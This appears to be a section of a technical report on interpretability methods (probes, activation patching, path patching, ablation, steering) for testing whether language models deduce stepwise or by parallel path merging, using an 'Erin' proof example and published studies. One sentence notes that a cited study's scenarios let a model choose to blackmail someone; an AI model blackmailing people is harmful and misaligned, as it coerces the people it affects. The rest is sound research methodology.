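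This is good evidence that the order of the steps matters, and the effect could not have come from written wording. But progress was uneven. Even after the right answer took the lead, later steps still changed the leading candidate, with a correction rate of 16.1% and a reversal rate of 15.6%. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a finer set of targets, probing every layer and latent step for the current state of a calculation, its next state and the final answer.

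### Position, length and wording

A step counter can succeed by counting something else. Take a probe for the number of steps left in the Erin problem, and compare these four texts:

| Text written so far | Words | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Erin is cold, so Erin is rough. | 7 | 1 |
| Dave is young, so Dave is kind. | 7 | 2 |
| Erin is rough, because Erin is cold. | 7 | 1 |
| Dave is young, so Dave is kind. Erin is cold, so Erin is rough. | 14 | 1 |

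A probe that uses only token position predicts the same number of steps for the top two texts, although only one has made progress towards the answer. It also predicts different numbers for the top and bottom texts, even though they have the same number of steps left. Adding such detours to the test data directly controls for both position and length. If both facts are about Erin, so that the detour becomes "Erin is young, so Erin is kind", the probe cannot rely on her name.

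The countdown is a baseline here too. For the Erin problem, it starts at 2 and subtracts one per written inference, so it wrongly gives 1 after the detour about Dave. A probe that gives the correct answer, 2, must have accounted for what that step contributed. This requires training problems with a range of proof depths, because if they all had depth 2, the number of steps written would determine the number left.

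Markers such as "so", "therefore" or "Step 2" are another cue. The third text in the table controls for this by reversing the sentence and replacing "so" with "because". The word "Wait", which reasoning models often use when they begin to reconsider, shows why this control matters. Merzouk and colleagues found that the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at this word in Qwen3-4B's solutions, but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions. The model may represent that it has more work to do, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" usually comes before a lot of text. They matched positions but not words, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations. One could insert "Wait" where the model has nothing to correct and see whether the estimate still rises.

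Their counting tasks contain a clearer case. When a model counts down to 0, the number it has just written is roughly how many numbers are left. A probe trained on counting down had an error of 4.1 tokens on that task and 183.8 on counting up, where always guessing the median had an error of 117.8. This is probably because a large number means many numbers are left when counting down but few when counting up.

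Researchers also have to decide where to read the hidden state. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds the end of each written step by pattern matching and probes there. For GSM8K, its probe predicts whether the step adds, subtracts or multiplies, which may already be clear from the symbols in the step. Another probe predicts how many brackets are still open in a sequence. This is a better test of tracking because the number can go down as well as up, so position alone cannot predict it. For PrOntoQA, the target is the final truth value, which is the same at every step of a problem, so all the steps of a problem must go into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising the problem.

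### A probe that takes the last step itself

Even a simple probe can complete an inference that the model has not made. Suppose the last token's hidden state at layer 8 contains two readable binary features: r is 1 if the model has derived "Erin is rough", and s is 1 if the problem contains rule 5. A linear probe trained to detect "Erin is white" can compute r + s − 1.5, which is positive only when both features are 1. Its output will then indicate that the model has finished the proof at layer 8, although the model might not apply rule 5 until layer 14.

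*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains two probes at every layer, one for the facts the model has retrieved and one for the final answer, and treats high accuracy on the answer as a sign that the reasoning is complete at that layer. But if the task is to order two people by age and both ages are linearly readable, a linear probe can compute the order itself by subtracting one age from the other. Its accuracy would then be high at the layer where the model has the ages, even if the model has not yet compared them.

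This kind of error moves the estimate about one step early. If it affects every conclusion equally, the order in which "rough" and "white" become readable is still informative, but the estimated number of completed steps is not.

Vompa and Tammet's method largely avoids this because the probe has no labels to learn from. For a pretrained model, one could train a probe only on given facts, such as whether the problem states that Erin is cold or that she is young, and then test it on conclusions. This training does not require the probe to learn any inferences. If the probe detects "Erin is rough" from layer 8 and "Erin is white" from layer 14, the model has probably represented each conclusion in the same way as a fact from the problem. If it detects neither, the model may still have derived them and stored them in another form.

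## Testing a recovered dependency by intervention

A recovered proof tree predicts which edits should change the model's answer. If the Erin tree describes how a model decides whether Erin is white, editing "Erin is cold" should change its answer, and editing "Dave is young" should not. A probe only reads the model's internal state, so it can't check this.

The simplest check is to edit the text and see whether the answer changes. This shows which premises the model depends on, but not where in the model the dependency lies or whether "Erin is rough" plays any part in it. Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another, can test both.

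### Building pairs of problems

Each test compares two problems that differ in one premise. Patching copies hidden states position by position, so both problems need the same number of tokens, with the edited word in the same place. Some models split "young" into two tokens but keep "cold" as one, so swapping these words would shift every later word.

It also helps to use only words already in the problem. Swapping "cold" for "young" in statement 1 makes "Erin is white" false, while swapping "young" for "cold" in statement 2 leaves it true. Both edits involve the same two words, so a difference in their effects is unlikely to come from the words themselves.

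Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only what differs between the two versions. Changing "cold" to "young" in statement 1 traces the attribute, while changing "Erin" to "Dave" traces the person it describes. According to the tree, both edits should make the answer false, but a model could pass one test and fail the other.

When a question has only two possible answers, a patch that only damages the model will often produce the predicted one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore designs each intervention to have a known target answer and counts how often the model switches to it. In the Erin problem, one could ask what colour Erin is and edit rule 5 to end in "green". A patch that only damaged the model might stop it from answering "white" but would rarely make it answer "green".

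### Patching one premise at a time

1. Run the model on the edited problem and save the hidden states over the edited premise after every layer.
2. Run it on the original problem, but after one chosen layer, overwrite the hidden states over that premise with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and measure the answer.
4. Repeat for every layer and every premise, including the distractors.

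The usual measure is the logit difference, logit("true") − logit("false"), where a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still because it misses any effect too small to change the answer.

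The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. The logit difference in the original run is 4.0, so the model answers "true".

| Premise | Edit | Tree's prediction | Change when patched after layer 4 | Change when patched after layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Erin is cold | cold → young | "False" | −7.1 | −0.4 |
| 2. Dave is young | young → cold | No change | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3. If someone is cold then they are rough | cold → young | "False" | −6.4 | −5.2 |
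| 4. If someone is young then they are kind | young → cold | No change | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5. If someone is rough then they are white | rough → kind | "False" | −6.9 | −6.6 |

Patching any of the three needed premises after layer 4 pushes the logit difference below zero, while patching a distractor there hardly changes it. Patching statement 1 after layer 12 no longer matters. The model still depends on Erin being cold, but by then other tokens hold that information, so patching only after layer 12 would wrongly suggest that statement 1 was irrelevant.

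The distractors also show how much the answer shifts when nothing relevant has changed. In a real experiment, this baseline would be a distribution over hundreds of problems, and a premise would count as needed only if its effect clearly exceeded it.

Researchers often rescale the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch had the same effect as editing the text:

effect = (LD original − LD patched) / (LD original − LD edited)

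LD is the logit difference. If LD is −4.0 on the edited version of statement 1, the effect after layer 4 is 7.1 / 8.0, or 0.89. For a distractor, LD is nearly the same in the original and edited runs, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. A distractor's effect therefore has to be measured by the raw change in LD.

### Second proofs and backup heads

Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above noising, because it puts values from an altered run into an intact one. Denoising is the reverse. It starts from the edited problem, copies in values from the original and checks whether the original answer returns. The two can give different results when the answer depends on two things, A and B, and the edited problem changes both:

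| | Noising one of them | Denoising one of them |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Changes the answer | Does not restore the answer |
| Either A or B is enough | Does not change the answer | Restores the answer |

A single proof belongs in the first row because it needs all its premises. Noising identifies each premise, but if the edited problem changed statements 1, 3 and 5 together, restoring only one of them would have no effect.

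A problem with a second proof falls in the second row. Suppose we add "Erin is red" and "If someone is red then they are white". Noising "Erin is cold" now has no effect, even in a model that derives "Erin is rough" and uses it, because the other proof still leads to "true". To reveal the dependency, one can start from a problem in which Erin is neither cold nor red and restore one fact at a time. This masking is another reason to choose problems with only one proof.

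A model may also contain backup heads, which are attention heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when another head fails. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head appeared only about 30% as important as it was. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one makes it look unimportant, and their effect is visible only when both are removed. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute (a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs), so in practice researchers remove whole groups of heads that they already suspect.

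### Testing the link between two statements

Patching a premise shows that the answer depends on it. A tree also implies that the influence of "Erin is cold" passes through rule 3 before it reaches rule 5. Path patching can test this route by changing only what one part of the model receives from another.

This is possible because a hidden state is a sum of the contributions of earlier layers. If x is the original input to a head R, and S is an earlier head that contributes to it, path patching gives R the input

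x′ = x + S(edited) − S(original)

S(edited) and S(original) are S's contributions in the two runs. Only R receives the altered input. R's new output then passes through the rest of the model, and the change in the logit difference measures how much the answer depends on the path from S to R.

Suppose head S copies "cold" from statement 1 to the tokens of rule 3, and head R later moves the result to rule 5. If altering the path from S to R removes most of statement 1's effect, the influence follows the route in the tree. If altering the path has no effect, "cold" may have gone directly to the last token. Heimersheim and Nanda give a related case in which one head affects the answer directly and a second head only strengthens the signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish that case from a chain, because it shows both heads as important in either one.

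Testing for an intermediate conclusion takes a further step, because a hidden state that seems to encode "Erin is rough" may encode only "cold". One can make Erin rough for a different reason by changing statement 1 to "Erin is young" and rule 3 to "If someone is young then they are rough". One can then copy the hidden state at the end of rule 3 into a run where statement 1 reads "Erin is kind" and the other premises are unchanged. That run would normally end in "false". If it ends in "true", the copied state carried more than the word "cold", which never describes Erin in the first problem, and more than the new rule, which does not apply to kind people. This test is strong but not conclusive, because the state could still hold the fact and the rule without having combined them.

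### Erasing what a probe reads

Another approach deletes the information that a probe found and checks whether the model can still answer. This is called amnesic probing. For a linear probe with direction w, scaled to length 1, the edit to a hidden state h is

h′ = h − (w · h − m) w

where m is the average of w · h over many problems. Afterwards, every statement gets the same score from the probe. Other directions may contain the same information, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited states, removes its direction too, and continues until no probe beats its baseline. As a control, one removes the same number of random directions.

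If accuracy falls much further than in the control, the model uses something in the erased directions, but it may not be the property the researcher had in mind. In the Erin problem, a probe for height partly detects the difference between facts and rules, so erasing its direction could leave the model unable to tell "Erin is cold" from a conditional sentence. The model would then fail with almost any method of answering.

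Unchanged accuracy after an erasure is also ambiguous. If the researcher erases "Erin is rough" after layer 8, layer 9 can derive it again from the premises, which are still available. The erasure therefore has to cover all later layers, which makes general damage more likely. Patching gives more specific evidence because it replaces the information with a known alternative, so the researcher can predict a particular new answer.

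### The heads that choose the next step

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues applied patching to deduction one attention head at a time. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4 on generated problems in which single letters stand for statements, as in "If Q then P". After seeing a few solved examples, the models write one line per inference, giving the known facts they use, the rule and the conclusion.

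The models were least confident at three points in each line: when they chose a premise, when they chose whether to add another premise or stop, and when they chose a rule. Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed a type of corrupted prompt for each of these decisions, and a fourth for the order of the steps. These are examples:

| What changes | Original prompt | Corrupted prompt | Decision affected |
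|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Q is true | K is true | Whether to use Q or K next |
| Rule content | V alone gives N | V and B together give N | Whether to stop after V |
| Rule content | Rule 2 applies to O | Rule 2 needs P, which is unknown | Whether to apply rule 2 or rule 5 |
| Order of steps in the solved examples | Continue from the newest conclusion | Go back to an earlier fact | Which premise to use next |

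A program checked that the two prompts in each pair had the same structure. Nguyen and colleagues then patched each head and computed its average indirect effect, the mean change in the answer that passes through that head. They also used path patching to measure the strongest connections between the highest-scoring heads.

For each decision, patching a group of about 3% of all heads into the corrupted run, at the point where the model makes the decision, restored most of the original behaviour. Corrupting the same heads in the original run largely removed that behaviour. Together, these results make it less likely that a second, undetected mechanism also produced the behaviour.

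The effect of the heads that read facts and rules was spread across more heads, while choosing a rule depended on few. A single head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average indirect effect above 30%, and the highest effect in the Qwen models was above 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule is easier to localise because the model has already written the rule's premise. Once it has written M, it only has to find the rule that begins "If M", which is more like looking something up than planning a proof. The heads sensitive to the order of steps had weaker effects that varied between models.

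*A Implies B* (2024), a study of propositional logic, likewise found separate families of heads for locating a rule, moving it, processing facts and deciding.

#### Removing the heads

Nguyen and colleagues next set the output of selected heads to zero at every token. For each decision, they removed the five heads with the highest scores for reading the relevant information and the five with the highest scores for making the decision (eight of each in phi-4). This is about 1% of the model's heads per decision and 3% for all three, or at most 30 of 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a control, they removed a random 3% of heads and averaged the results over three draws.

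On the generated problems, removing even the 1% groups of heads hurt performance more than removing a random 3% of heads. Without any of the three groups, the share of correct inference steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Performance on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter fell in the same pattern, although Nguyen and colleagues had selected the heads using other problems. In phi-4, accuracy dropped to 44.6% on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and to 29.2% on a version of ProofWriter with three, both slightly below chance. The models still wrote their steps in the right format, but the reasoning was wrong.

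The paper is less clear about how specific these heads are to deduction. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for any one decision reduced performance about as much as removing random heads. The introduction describes the loss on MMLU as small, but the results section reports that removing all three groups reduced performance substantially more than removing the same share of heads at random. This latter result suggests that some of these heads perform general operations that deduction in this format constantly needs, such as matching a word to an earlier occurrence of it.

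The random control is also weaker than it could be. Its heads came from the whole model, whereas the chosen heads sit mainly in certain layers, and some layers may be more sensitive to damage than others. Choosing random heads from the same layers would remove this difference.

### Dependence between written sentences

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can intervene on the text without access to the model's internals. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests whether each written step depends on the premises that the gold proof assigns to it. The test replaces a category in a premise with an invented word, reruns the model and checks whether the step's conclusion changes. A second version only rephrases the premise, from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y", to catch steps that change for no logical reason.

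On 50 PrOntoQA problems, this method recovered GPT-4o's gold dependencies with an F1 of 0.806. A simple comparison of the two texts, without parsing the conclusions, did nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.787. All 33 dependencies that the method missed in its main setting involved opening facts such as "Alex is a wumpus".

The main setting replaces the word everywhere it appears. In the Erin problem, that would turn "cold" into "zqcold" in both statement 1 and rule 3. "Erin is rough" still follows, so a perfect reasoner would not change its conclusion either. Nakamura counts such cases, which make up 66% of the problems, as a sign of "right answer, wrong reasoning", but they all result from replacing the word everywhere, and none is evidence of bad reasoning. Replacing the word in only one premise breaks the proof as intended, but it also changes every later step. Precision fell to 0.602 with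 this replacement, and filtering out the changes in later steps brought it back up to 0.756.

#### Rewriting a sentence and continuing

*Thought Anchors* studies dependence on sentences that the model itself wrote. It uses 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, half of them correct, by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions average 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model continues 100 times from the text that includes it and 100 times from just before it. The importance of sentence S is

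importance(S) = D[ p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The measure includes only continuations in which the replacement differs in meaning from S. Without this restriction, the model might replace "Erin is cold, so Erin is rough" with "Since Erin is cold, she is rough", and the original sentence would look unimportant.

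In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading towards the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence, which led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

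Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including any effect it has through later sentences. The paper's other test, blocking all attention to the sentence, is meant to isolate direct links. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared such blocking scores with a graph of which steps support which, annotated from the text. The scores identified the annotated links no better than a rule that picks the nearest steps. Some of the mismatch may come from the annotations, since the language model that drew most of the links reached an F1 of only 0.646 against human annotators. Still, a graph from attention blocking can't simply be treated as a proof graph.

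*Thought Anchors* also compared removing receiver heads, whose attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences, with removing the same number of control heads from each layer. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 256 receiver heads reduced it to 48.8%, and removing 256 control heads reduced it to 52.7%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Removing 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's total, reduced accuracy to 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for control heads. Receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model still worked after losing many of them.

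#### Sentences that come back

Written reasoning contains a lot of repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that changing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, since the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) deals with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in all of them. A step that repeats an earlier result can have no effect in the first test but a clear effect in the second. Similarly, when a conclusion has a second proof, noising a premise of the first may have no effect even though denoising that premise does.

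The model may also write the content of a deleted sentence again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many times the text must be resampled before that content stays out, and measures the sentence's effect only on continuations where the content never returns. The paper's scenarios let a model choose to blackmail someone, so its numbers don't carry over to deduction, but its comparison of methods is useful. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences that the model itself produced at that point. The inserted sentences also changed the final decision less.

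A model that reads "Erin is not rough" in the middle of its own proof may treat it as a mistake and correct it. The next step would then seem not to depend on Erin being rough, even though the model had derived that again from the premises.

### Effects without a dependency

An intervention can also change the answer when the model does not normally use the link being tested. One reason is that patched values may lie outside the model's normal range. Setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an input that may never occur otherwise. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive, and copying it from a run on a similar problem is usually less disruptive still. Even a copied output can be abnormal in combination with the model's other activations. If a patch after layer 12 makes statement 1 read "Erin is young" while the tokens of rule 3 already encode "Erin is rough", the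 activations contain a contradiction that no real problem produces. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges the same weakness in blocking attention to a sentence.

Removing a head is hard to interpret when the head has several functions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found three heads that read facts, rules and rule conditions, and one that contributes to several decisions. Removing such a head doesn't show which of its functions the answer needed, and the same problem applies to the heads that Hou and colleagues removed from GPT-2. Some heads lower accuracy on a task, so removing them raises it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a partial account of a mechanism can then seem complete, because it leaves out some helpful heads and all the harmful ones.

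The logit difference can also make damage look like partial recovery. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a patch that damages the model and makes it less sure of everything will lower that logit. Checking the logits for "true" and "false" separately shows when this has happened.

#### Patching along a single direction

Researchers sometimes patch only the component of a hidden state along a probe's direction. This is more precise than patching the whole state, but it can create an effect out of information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if Erin is rough and −1 if she isn't, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, and the model answers "true" when it is positive, but it is 0 both in the run where Erin is rough and in the run where she isn't. A probe with direction (1, 1) classifies both runs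 correctly. Patching along that direction from the first run into the second changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the model answers "true".

The original run has the state (1, 0) and the edited run (−1, 0). Suppose the chosen direction is v = (1, 1)/√2, which separates the two states correctly. Patching the edited run along v gives

(−1, 0) + [v · (1, 0) − v · (−1, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

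The second number is now 1, and the answer changes to "true". The patch has switched on a pathway that was inactive in both runs, which makes it look as if the model had used the information that Erin is rough. Copying the whole hidden state gives (1, 0) and does not change the answer. When patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the entire state, this kind of illusion is a likely cause.

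#### Steering

Steering adds a multiple αw of a probe's direction w to the hidden state, which can change more than the property the probe detects. If the model represents another feature along a direction u, steering changes that feature by α(w · u). With α = 10 and w · u = 0.2, the feature changes by 2, which may be enough to affect the answer. An improvement like the one Zhong and colleagues obtained by steering towards a proof graph could therefore come from a feature unrelated to the graph.

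A better test is to steer the model towards a specific error and ask it several questions. Pushing the representation of "Erin is rough" towards "Erin is not rough" should make the model answer that Erin is not white. It should still answer that Erin is cold and Dave is kind, since neither depends on Erin being rough. If those answers change as well, the steering has done more than alter one step of the proof.

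## Telling stepwise chaining from parallel search

Recovering the gold tree with a probe, and confirming by patching that the answer depends on every premise in it, don't establish how the model combined those premises, because several algorithms use the same premises and fit the same tree. Stepwise chaining makes one inference after another, forward from the facts or backward from the question. Path merging joins pieces of many possible proofs at once and finishes in far fewer rounds.

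### A chain of eight implications

Suppose a problem contains the fact "Erin is P0" and eight rules, where P0 to P8 stand for attributes like "cold" and "rough". Rule 1 is "If someone is P0 then they are P1", rule 2 leads from P1 to P2, and so on up to rule 8, which leads from P7 to P8. The question is whether Erin is P8. The only gold proof has depth 8.

Forward chaining starts from the fact and applies whichever rule's condition is met. Backward chaining starts from the question and finds a rule whose conclusion matches it, then a rule whose conclusion matches the first rule's condition. Path merging starts from the rules, without involving Erin at first. It joins neighbouring rules into two-step rules, then joins those into four-step rules, and so on.

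| Round | Forward chaining | Backward chaining | Path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erin is P1 | P7 would be enough | Seven two-step rules, from P0 → P2 to P6 → P8 |
| 2 | Erin is P2 | P6 would be enough | Five four-step rules, from P0 → P4 to P4 → P8 |
| 3 | Erin is P3 | P5 would be enough | P0 → P8 |
| 4 | Erin is P4 | P4 would be enough | Finished |
| 8 | Erin is P8 | P0 would be enough, and Erin is P0 | Finished |

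A chain of 16 rules takes 16 rounds stepwise and four by merging. Rounds don't match layers exactly, because a transformer usually uses a layer to bring the two ends of each rule together, and path merging needs a final lookup to apply P0 → P8 to Erin. Still, this eight-rule chain takes about eight layers or more with the stepwise methods and only about five with path merging.

Merging takes fewer rounds but does more work in each. Here it builds 13 combined rules, although seven well-chosen merges would be enough, because it has no way to pick out in advance the ones the question will need.

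### What a probe and a patch would show

A model that answers chains much longer than its number of layers can't be working stepwise, unless it uses a shortcut. But a model that fails on such chains isn't necessarily working stepwise. Vompa and Tammet's models needed about eight layers per step, which is more than any of the three algorithms requires. A more informative test is to double the length of the chain and see how many layers the model then needs. Stepwise chaining needs twice as many, and path merging needs one more.

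Distractors also help. Here are three side chains one could add to the problem, and whether each algorithm would process them:

| Side chain | Forward chaining | Backward chaining | Path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Erin is Q0", Q0 → Q1, Q1 → Q2 | Yes, it derives that Erin is Q2 | No | Yes |
| R0 → R1, R1 → P8, and nobody is R0 | No | Yes, it looks for R1 and then R0 | Yes |
| S0 → S1, S1 → S2, with no link to Erin or P8 | No | No | Yes |

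Editing these rules one at a time leaves the answer unchanged under all three algorithms, so the premise tests from the previous section can't distinguish them. A probe can, by checking which side chains are detectable in the activations. The third side chain is the most useful, because combining S0 → S1 with S1 → S2 serves a purpose only in a merging model.

The probe might combine the two rules itself, so a patch is safer. One can save the hidden state over "If someone is S1 then they are S2" and copy it into a problem where Erin is S0, the rule S0 → S1 is missing, and the question is whether Erin is S2. The answer there should be "false". If the copied state turns it into "true", the state contained the merged rule S0 → S2, although nothing in the original problem depended on it. (In a model whose tokens see only earlier text, S0 → S1 has to come first in the original problem.)

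Patching the rules' tokens at different layers shows the order in which the model uses the rules. Suppose that a stepwise model chains rules at the last token, reading one per round, and that in a merging model each rule's tokens collect the rules before it in the chain. In a chain of eight rules, forward chaining has used rules 1 to 3 after round 3, so patching any of rules 4 to 8 still changes the answer. Backward chaining has used rules 8, 7 and 6, so patching any of rules 1 to 5 still changes it. In the merging model, patching changes the answer only at the tokens of rules 2, 4, 6 and 8 after round 1, rules 4 and 8 after round 2, and rule 8 after round 3, because those tokens already hold copies of the other rules.

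Finally, one can measure how many intermediate conclusions a probe can read after each layer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* works out the expected curves for a related task. In a chain of T steps, a probe after layer ℓ should find ℓ/T of the intermediate results if the model works stepwise, and 2^ℓ/T if the number of steps covered doubles at each layer. For our eight-step chain, that is two results against four after layer 2, and three against eight after layer 3. According to the paper, a matching curve is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm.

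The order in which conclusions appear across layers can't by itself distinguish forward chaining from path merging, because conclusions near the facts come first under both. Hou and colleagues found that LLaMA identified statements at height 0 in earlier layers than statements at height 1, which is consistent with either mechanism.

### A small transformer that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found backward chaining and path merging in the same network. Their model reads the shuffled edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal (one of the leaves) and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. In this report's terms, each edge is a rule with one condition, the root is the fact and the goal is the question.

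The model has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorised them, since the paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees.

#### Deduction heads

Each edge takes up two tokens, the parent followed by the child. The head in layer 1 copies the parent into the child's token. A linear probe for the complete edge at the child's token had an F1 of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's token, the F1 was only 0.19 after the layer, because that token can't attend to the child that follows it. Layer 1 also copies the goal to the last token.

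Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the next layers deduction heads. Each one attends to the edge whose child is the node held at the last token, and copies that edge's parent to the last token. Layer 2 finds the goal's parent, layer 3 finds the goal's grandparent, and so on. This is backward chaining at one step per layer, and because it starts at layer 2, six layers can climb at most five edges.

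This algorithm suits trees because each node has only one parent, so the path up from the goal never branches, while the path down from the root forks repeatedly. In a deduction problem where several rules have the same conclusion, the path back from the goal branches too.

#### The causal checks

If the head in layer ℓ really writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, then its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that position. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs accordingly, a technique called causal scrubbing, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

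recovered share = (loss after swap − loss of guessing) / (loss of model − loss of guessing)

For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 100%. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch provides, because the hypothesis must predict which changes make no difference, and the two trees may differ in everything else.

On longer paths, the hypothesis still described the first four layers well, but the heads in the last two layers behaved differently. Swapping their outputs made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

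#### Paths longer than the model can climb

For these paths, the model also chains backward from other nodes, at tokens that have no other use, such as commas, or whose content an earlier layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these tokens register tokens. For example, the last token might hold the segment B → C → G, where G is the goal, while a register token holds A → E → B. Both segments include B, so the last token can copy the register token's segment and move up several levels at once.

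A linear probe read the stretches from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 of 0.93, although its training labels came from the model's attention patterns. The patching results are more convincing. Replacing the register tokens' hidden states with those from another tree had no effect for paths of up to four edges, very little for five, and a significant effect for longer ones.

The register tokens start climbing the tree before the model has read the goal. Each one tends to start from the same node label whatever the tree looks like (the token at position 36 usually starts at node 6). The model therefore computes many stretches of path that it never uses, and distractors should reveal these stretches if the model is merging paths.

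The model also uses a cruder mechanism. In the last two layers, it raises the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. This improves its guesses when the goal is still far away, because a leaf can't be on the path. A probe for the current node's children had an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6.

The detailed analysis covers only problems that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, even though the training problems listed them in shuffled order. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

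### Reachable sets at every vertex

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studies graphs in which routes can branch and rejoin. The model reads the edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and outputs the next vertex on a path to the goal. Models learned the task in much the same way when each edge was written in English as a rule, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

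They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Random graphs rarely need a lookahead above 2, and a model trained on them did poorly even at 5. They therefore generated graphs with uniformly distributed lookaheads of up to 20, adding extra vertices and edges to remove shortcuts. A six-layer model with one attention head per layer, in which every token can attend to every other, was nearly perfect on all their test sets after training on 883 million of these examples.

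#### Extracting the computation

Most methods in this report start from a hypothesis, such as a gold tree, and look for it in the model. Saparov and colleagues instead reconstruct what the model did on each input, in five steps:

1. Run the model normally, recording its hidden states, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, change each of the last token's attention weights, one at a time. Set the weight to 0, and separately raise it to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, mark the connection as important. (Raising weights matters because a head can signal something by attending to a token less.)
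3. Do the same in the earlier layers. A connection there counts as important if changing it lowers the answer's score by more than 0.4 or noticeably shifts a connection already marked in the last layer.
4. Find out why each important connection occurs. Replace one vertex in the input with an unused one, or erase the position information of one token, and recompute the match between the connection's query and key while holding earlier attention fixed. If the match changes enough, the token's hidden state must contain that piece of the input, and the head must use it.
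5. Work upward from the first layer, where each token contains only its own identity and position. A connection is explained if both of its tokens already contain the information it depends on, and the receiving token then gains the information of both. Finally, discard every connection that doesn't lead to the output.

The method produces a graph of the computation for one input. The number of model runs it needs grows with the number of layers, the square of the input length and the number of perturbations. Six layers, 128 tokens and 100 perturbations require about ten million runs per input, so the method suits only small models.

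#### What the graphs contain

The hypothesis was that the token for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the vertex attends to a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. If vertex 1 has {1, 3} and vertex 3 has {3, 5}, vertex 1 ends up with {1, 3, 5}. Every vertex does this in parallel, whether or not it is on the way to the goal, so the sets can double in size at each layer. The model could equally store, for each vertex, the vertices that can reach it.

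Saparov and colleagues tested this on 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path, an unbroken series of merges led from its token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer. Path merging explained almost all the inputs for the trained models, but the method did not find it in an untrained model.

This criterion shows that merging is present but does not rule out other mechanisms, because the analysis drops connections that are neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. The untrained model is an easy control because it has no algorithm. A better control would be a model trained to search one step per layer, which would test whether the method mistakes stepwise search for merging.

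The trained models also merged less efficiently than they could have, since one or both of the sets in a merge were often smaller than the largest available at that layer. A model with six layers can handle lookaheads of up to 20 without doubling its reach at every layer. The probing curve of a real merging model may therefore fall well below 2^ℓ/T. Inefficient merging also helps explain why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

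#### Larger graphs

As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer models that learned the training data, out of 14 random initializations per graph size, fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, bigger models didn't consistently need less training. When the model could write out its search, a constant number of layers was enough, but larger graphs remained hard to learn.

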